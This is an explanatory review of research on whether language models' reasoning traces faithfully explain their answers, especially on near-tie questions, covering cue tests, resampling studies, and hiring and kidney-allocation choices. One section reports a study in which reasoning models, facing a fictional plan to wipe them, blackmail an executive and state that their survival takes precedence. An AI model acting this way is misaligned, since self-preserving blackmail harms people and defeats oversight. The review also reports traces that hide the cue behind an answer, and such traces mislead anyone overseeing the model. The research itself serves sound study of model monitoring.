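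This looks like biased writing, except that the lean is towards the word "yes" rather than either film. There is some evidence that such leans exist before the reasoning starts. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes on activations from before the trace accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how often the model answered yes to different types of question. But that is the best result from many layers and positions, and it concerns types of question, not individual answers.

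The paper also considers whether reversing the question changes which facts the model recalls. If so, the trace could accurately report what the model recalled each time. This can't easily explain the pairs in which the model kept the same facts but changed its argument. For example, when asked whether a salt flat in Argentina is south of a river in India, Gemini 2.5 Flash often objected that places on different continents can't be compared in this way. When the question was reversed, it compared their latitudes without objection. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs had a changed argument but no inconsistent facts.

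More reasoning could lead a model to give a clear answer where it had been uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one response without a clear yes or no on 27.1% of questions when it had up to 1,024 thinking tokens, but on only 6.5% when it had up to 64,000. The rate of unfaithful pairs rose from 0.04% (2 pairs) to 0.25% (about 12 pairs). About 80% of the pairs that were unfaithful at the higher limit had produced at least one unclear response at the lower one. These counts are very small, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that GPT-OSS-20B replaced a refusal with a confident wrong answer when it reasoned for longer.

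Allowing "N/A" as an answer helped only some models. The rate fell from 7.42% to 4.76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 2.17% to 1.03% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It barely improved for GPT-4o-mini, from 13.49% to 12.81%, and got slightly worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### A document against the model's memory

A model can also start near a tie when a document contradicts something it has learned only weakly. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), eight models or model variants answered 200 factual questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones. Each question came with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer. The models reasoned step by step, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered.

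On obscure subjects, models were more likely to follow the document when they were less confident, but the subject's fame within that group did not predict whether they followed it. Models also gave slightly higher confidence ratings when they had known the fact beforehand (a correlation of 0.13). This pattern would be expected if a document overrides an uncertain memory more easily, and the comparison is among similarly obscure questions rather than between easy and hard ones.

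Across all questions and prompts, six of the eight variants followed the document more often when they were less confident, with correlations from −0.16 to −0.23. The two variants of Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no correlation (−0.02 and 0.01). But Claude did follow the document more often when less confident on obscure subjects, where its memory was weak, in the two prompts where the model had to weigh the document against its memory. The correlation there was −0.59 for Claude and −0.73 for GPT-4o.

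Jeripity Venkata suggests that the link disappeared in the pooled data because Claude often followed the document confidently when told to use its own knowledge. That can't be the full explanation, since the −0.59 already includes those responses for obscure subjects. The pooled data also include a prompt that told models to answer only from the document. Nearly all of them did, and their ratings under that prompt measured confidence in the document, which may have weakened the overall correlation.

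The traces often changed little when the answer did. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and resisted it under another. These paired traces had an average similarity in meaning of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.14 for traces on unrelated questions. In both of its traces about Tsutomu Seki, Claude described him as an astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar. It allowed in one that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, as the document claimed, but rejected the claim in the other. It rated its confidence at 4 both times.

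The trace may still have affected the answer. This kind of measure mostly picks up the topic, so the remark about a second Tsutomu Seki could have decided the answer while hardly changing the score. The two prompts also contained different instructions, which may have changed the answer directly.

This preprint, by one independent researcher, relies on stated confidence. The models rated their confidence after reasoning, so the reasoning may have produced the ratings, and the data don't show by what margin a model favored its first answer. The main analysis also leaves out responses that gave neither the correct answer nor the document's. Depending on the model, these made up 22% to 51% of responses on obscure subjects. Many were hedges, so the analysis excludes some of the closest calls.

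### Choosing between two patients

Moral choices leave a model the least to compute. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers compared the models' choices with those of people who had been given the same 14 pairs.

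When people and eight models had to pick one of two patients, 17.3% of the human answers went to the less popular patient of the pair, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. When they could also choose to flip a coin, people did so at fairly similar rates across the scenarios, while most models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip more often than the other models but much less often than people. Other wordings of this option, such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", made little difference in most models.

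The experiments don't show that there was a near tie for the reasoning to hide. Nine of the 14 pairs differed in a single attribute, so many weren't balanced. The researchers compared the models' priorities with human ones on a separate set of cases known to divide people, but they didn't offer the coin flip there. They also didn't compare the models' choices with and without reasoning or measure how close the first answers were.

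The models may rarely have been undecided because of the rules they used to choose. In another experiment with eight patient profiles, two DeepSeek models always preferred the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. A model with such a rule will be undecided only when the ages are equal. People were more willing to trade one attribute against another, and sometimes chose the older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The model can therefore have a clear preference between two patients even when people find the choice close.

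Comparing one model with many people is also difficult, because a split among people doesn't show that any of them was torn. If 60 of 100 people choose patient A, all 100 may be certain of their choice. When a person chooses the coin flip, that is better evidence that they were undecided.

Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions in which 132 people either chose one of two patients or flipped a coin. None of the models had expressed indecision before training, and afterwards they often did. But in over 60% of the cases where the models flipped a coin, the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because two people can respond differently to the same pair, and a model given only the patients' details can't predict which person will flip a coin.

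### Confidence after a close start

Fu and colleagues found that on exam questions, reasoning tends to raise a model's confidence in both right and wrong answers. When a question has no agreed answer, there is no accuracy score to check whether the added confidence is justified.

The final probability is a poor guide to whether the model started near a tie or was already fairly sure. If a trace adds 4 to the log-odds of an answer that started at 55%, the answer ends at 98.5%. An answer that started at 95% ends at the same probability if the trace adds only 1.26.

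The trace may not reveal the difference either. In the comparison of *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*, Claude expressed doubt about the dates in 32% of its thinking traces but never in its final responses. It answered yes in 48 of 50 responses across the question and its reverse, so generating many traces for only one of the two questions would not have exposed the inconsistency.

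## Whether reasoning that settles a close call also explains it

Suppose the model answers no when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Ural, and its trace gives their lengths as 2,850 km and 2,900 km. If it had recalled 2,400 km for the Ural, it would have answered yes, so the recalled length decided the answer. But the trace doesn't explain why the model recalled 2,900 km instead of 2,400 km, which is most of what needs explaining on a close call.

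### Influence and faithfulness can come apart

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that research on faithfulness mostly tests something narrower than whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. It tests whether the model fits a simple causal chain:

question → trace → answer

A model passes the test if its answer depends only on the text of the trace. According to nostalgebraist, passing is neither necessary nor sufficient for the trace to accurately report how the model reached its answer.

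It isn't necessary because the trace and the answer may both come from the same earlier process:

trace ← internal reasoning → answer

On the Thames question, the model may retrieve the fact that the Danube is much longer before it writes any reasoning, then state that fact correctly in the trace and answer yes. Deleting the trace would not change the answer, but the trace still gives the real reason for it.

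Reasoning that settles a close call doesn't necessarily explain it, because the answer may depend on the trace in a way that readers can't see. The essay gives the example of a trace that appears to argue for an answer on one ground while secretly encoding another. This can also happen without a secret code. When Gemini compared two novels, someone reading only one trace could not have seen that its page estimates changed with the direction of the question.

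The essay also criticises tests that insert mistakes. It imagines an experimenter who takes control of someone's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets them finish a sentence about the language of Paris. Someone who says "French" fails the test because the answer doesn't follow from the inserted words, even though it is correct.

On a near tie, a model has no firm knowledge that conflicts with the inserted text, so it should follow the text more often. A test that equates faithfulness with causal dependence would therefore rate reasoning traces as more faithful on near ties than on settled questions, even if the traces were equally accurate.

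*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses a stricter definition. The trace must contain enough information to produce the answer, the prompt must not affect the answer except through the trace, and the trace must help cause the answer. The Thames trace would fail the last requirement. The stricter definition makes sense for monitoring because one trace that happens to be accurate doesn't guarantee that the next will be. But according to this paper too, a trace can be necessary for the answer and still leave out information from the prompt that mattered.

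### Answers that switched to a misleading cue

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* tests influence and faithfulness together by adding a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions. The researchers pick an option at random, then add either a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks it is the answer or a block of metadata with that option in an answer field.

Each model answered with and without the cue, and the researchers kept only the cases where the answer switched to the cued option. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the trace acknowledged the cue as a reason for the answer; just mentioning the cue didn't count. The score is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledged the cue in this way, adjusted for switches that would happen by chance.

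| Models | Metadata, common sense | Metadata, science | Professor, common sense | Professor, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (3) | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.01–0.11 |
| Reasoning-trained (2) | 0.68–0.72 | 0.33–0.44 | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.42 |
| Distilled (3) | 0.02–0.41 | 0.00–0.17 | 0.33–0.42 | 0.43–0.51 |

The researchers then followed the probability of the cued answer through each trace. If the cue had fixed the answer and the trace concealed this, the probability should have been high from the start. In two of the distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it often rose step by step in traces that never acknowledged the cue, and the curves were similar in traces that did. In the reasoning-trained models, the probability started high and stayed fairly level, even when the trace acknowledged the cue. So some traces seem to have led the model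 to an answer without giving the cue as a reason, while others changed the probability little even though they cited the cue.

The rising curves are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper's main example is R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on commonsense questions, where the model's forced answers were no more accurate than guessing. The probability of any final answer could therefore start low and rise, regardless of what the trace contributed.

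Answers can also switch by chance. If a model's traces split evenly between two of five options, a randomly chosen cue with no effect would still appear to switch the answer on about 10% of such questions, compared with about 2% if the split were 95–5. The score corrects for this overall, but nobody can tell which individual switches happened by chance. In some of the traces that failed to acknowledge the cue, the cue may have had no effect, and this would be most common near a tie.

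Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that omits a hint is incomplete, not unfaithful, since a short text has to leave out much of what the model computed. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Models given more computation when answering mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The researchers also found that a hint could change the answer through the trace without being mentioned in it.

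The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations matters less near a tie. If a hint adds 0.5 to existing log-odds of 2.94, a trace that omits it can still give nearly all of the reason for the answer. If the model was evenly split, the hint may be the only thing that favoured one answer, and a trace that omits it leaves out the most important part of the explanation.

### Resampling from inside a trace

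The cue test relies on forced answers, whereas resampling shows where the reasoning is heading.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled GPT-3.5's responses token by token. They generated one response to each question and, at every position, listed the alternative tokens that had a probability of at least 5%. They then replaced the original token with each alternative, let the model finish the response 30 times, and had a second model extract the final answers. This took about a million tokens per question, so they tested only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

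One question required the name of an American actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" and went on to name Mia Sara. After that token, almost every continuation gave the same wrong answer. The model's confidence in an answer rose from about 40% at the first token to near certainty at the last. Writing "Mia" decided the answer, and the response supported it with a false birth date.

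A statistical test found at least one sudden change of this kind in 63% of responses on a letter-joining task, 43% on MMLU and none on a coin-flip task. The rates on the other three question-answering tasks were 27–32%.

In the seventh task, which had no correct answer, the model wrote a short story that had to finish with one of two given endings. Only 7% of these stories had a sudden change in the odds of the two endings at a word the model wrote, but an alternative word could often have caused one. The researchers estimated that the model had only a 27% chance of writing a whole story without sampling a token that would sharply change the odds.

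That estimate may exaggerate how unstable the stories were. The researchers weighted each sampled continuation by its probability, even though sampling already produces probable continuations more often. A few of the 30 continuations could therefore dominate the result and make two similar tokens appear to have different effects.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled whole sentences, using a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters. They picked ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. To score a sentence, they took these steps:

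1. Generate 100 continuations from just before the sentence, so that the model writes something else in its place or repeats it.
2. Generate 100 continuations from just after the sentence.
3. Discard continuations from the first set if the replacement means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

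D = Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of continuations ending in a given answer without the sentence, q is the share with it, and the sum runs over all the answers. If a sentence moves a yes/no question from 50% to 80% yes, its score is 0.22. The same change in log-odds starting from 95% yes moves the model to 98.7%, and the score is only 0.03. So this score also tends to be higher when the model starts near a tie.

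In one trace, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for 20 when, in sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal first. The share of correct continuations then rose sharply, and the model eventually got the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across the 20 traces, sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt scored higher than calculations when importance was measured by the effect on continuations, but calculations scored highest under forced answering.

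The rest of that trace explains very well why the answer is 19, but not why the model converted the number in this run. Runs without that sentence were much less likely to reach the right answer. The study selected problems whose traces split, but it didn't measure the margin of the first answer or compare these problems with settled ones.

### Stated reasons with little effect

A stated reason can also have almost no influence on the decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a fictional scenario in which an AI agent reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled 100 times from each sentence.

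Models often repeat an idea after it is removed once, so the researchers resampled until the idea stayed out of the trace. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them hardly affected the outcome (scores of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that formed a plan had more effect.

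These results suggest that the statement about survival wasn't the model's reason, though a reader would probably take it as one. The researchers don't rule out a self-preservation motive that the model didn't put into words. They started only from traces that ended in blackmail, so the results are not evidence about close calls.

The same paper suggests that experiments with inserted text may underestimate the influence of reasoning. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, and sentences from other traces, had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself wrote at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. This may not apply to every task, since on mathematics problems the model carried on as before after 32% of its own resampled sentences but only 9% of the handwritten ones.

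### Many small nudges

Macar and colleagues propose that a hint slightly changes many choices during the reasoning, such as which fact to recall or whether to check a step. They call this "nudged reasoning". Alternatively, a hint could fix the answer before the reasoning begins, leaving the model to write a justification.

The researchers tested this on 40 MMLU questions, adding a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. On each question, that answer was at least ten percentage points more common in 100 runs with the hint than in 100 runs without it. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They truncated the trace after each sentence, placed each partial trace after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times.

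The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was transplanted. The increase was usually gradual and did not come from any single sentence. Since the hint was no longer in the prompt, its influence must have come through the transplanted text. Across all the traces, the word "Wait", which often introduces a recheck, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

However, choosing traces that ended in the hinted answer would produce an increase even if the hint had done nothing, because any trace that ends in an answer has to get there from wherever it started. To measure the hint's effect, the researchers could transplant hinted traces regardless of their final answers and compare them with traces written without the hint. The choice of questions also adds some noise, since on a question that splits evenly, two sets of 100 runs will differ by ten points in the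 hinted direction about 8% of the time by chance.

Macar's group also point to earlier work in which hints left the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time, which they take as a sign of genuine but biased reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports somewhat higher success rates for hints, which changed the answer to the hinted option 20.2% to 44.6% of the time across 12 reasoning models, averaged over six kinds of hint. Neither result can distinguish nudging from post hoc reasoning, because hints could produce these rates either by nudging the reasoning or by completely fixing the answer on a minority of questions.

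If the nudged-reasoning account is right, hints should change answers most on questions whose traces split nearly evenly. Suppose a hint favouring "no" shifts ten choices in a trace by an average of 0.05 each in log-odds, for a total of 0.5. With the random pushes used earlier, the share of traces ending in "no" would rise from 45% to 58% on the Ural question, but only from 2.5% to 5% on the Thames question. This is an inference from arithmetic, since Macar and colleagues did not sort their questions by how close they were to a tie. It also wouldn't apply to a near tie that a calculation settles, such as the product of 7,919 and 13, because a small nudge is unlikely to change the result.

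*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) hypothesizes that a hint may have a stronger effect when the model starts out uncertain. *AMEL* (2026) tested something similar, but without looking at reasoning traces. It measured how much earlier messages in a conversation biased a model's yes/no judgements, and estimated the model's initial uncertainty by asking about each item ten times without those messages. The bias was about twice as large on uncertain items, and the rank correlation between uncertainty and the size of the bias was 0.47.

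This study does compare near ties with settled answers. It suggests that the messages influence a model more when the model's own evidence is weak, but the gap explanation also predicts a larger change in probability on uncertain items. The models were also confident on 79% of the items the study's author had labelled ambiguous.

### Hiring decisions that could go either way

Macar and colleagues also studied a choice without a correct answer. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. The résumé stayed the same while the name suggested a Black or white man or woman. The researchers selected eight prompts on which the decisions varied. On average, 46.3% of decisions favoured an interview. Different reasoning traces therefore ended in different decisions on these prompts, though the model may not have started near a tie.

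The researchers generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences. A group's effect is the average change in the share of yes decisions after the model writes a sentence from that group. On one résumé, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised that share by 7.5 points. On another, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the preceding text had already determined the answer.

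A sentence's meaning didn't always predict its effect. "So maybe he's overqualified" sounds like a reason to reject someone, but on four of the eight résumés it raised the share of yes decisions by 1.0 to 1.3 points. Differences this small could be noise. Alternatively, the preceding text may have already raised the concern more strongly, so that "maybe" softened it.

Models almost never mention a candidate's ethnicity or gender in such traces, but sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common for the Black woman's name than for the white man's (a correlation of 0.25). In a regression, the sentences in the trace accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. If those sentences included conclusions such as "the answer is no", the figure would be too high, because a conclusion matches the decision however the model reached it. The results are still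 consistent with nudging. For example, the name could have influenced whether the model remarked on seniority, and that remark could have influenced the decision.

### One question, a hundred traces

Suppose a model answers the question about the Danube and the Ural 100 times, reasoning each time. In 50 traces it recalls 2,400 km for the Ural and answers yes, and in the other 50 it recalls 2,900 km and answers no. Every trace contains a coherent reason for its answer. Nearly all of the variance in the answers comes from which trace the model happens to sample.

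Each trace decides the answer in its own run, because recalling a different length would have led to a different answer. But no trace explains why the model gave one answer rather than the other. The question and the model were the same in all 100 runs, so the random sampling of tokens determined which length the model recalled, and therefore which answer it gave.

A trace can still be faithful in a limited sense, since the model may really have compared the two lengths and answered accordingly. A reader can check those lengths, and if 2,900 km is wrong, the trace no longer supports the answer. But the reader can't infer from one trace that the model tends to answer "no", or that it would give the same reason again.

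One trace would explain much more on the multiplication question, where the calculation shows why the answer is no and nearly every run reaches the same result. A reader can't tell from a single trace whether a question is like this or a close call, but a few more traces would often show which it is. If the model's answers split evenly, five traces will all agree only about 6% of the time, and ten traces about 0.2% of the time. If the answers split 80–20, five traces will all agree about 33% of the time, and ten about 11%.

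With more traces, a reader can compare those that end in yes with those that end in no. If they differ mainly in the length given for the Ural, the step that gives it probably decides the answer. Resampling from just before and just after that step would test this.

Repeated traces can show what affects how often a model answers yes. A researcher could remove a hint, change a name or reverse the question, then generate a new set of traces. If the share of yes answers rises from 50% to 60%, the change to the prompt explains the shift, though not the answer in any one run, which still depends on a random draw. Detecting a shift of that size reliably takes nearly 400 traces of each version. With 100 of each, a 10-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.
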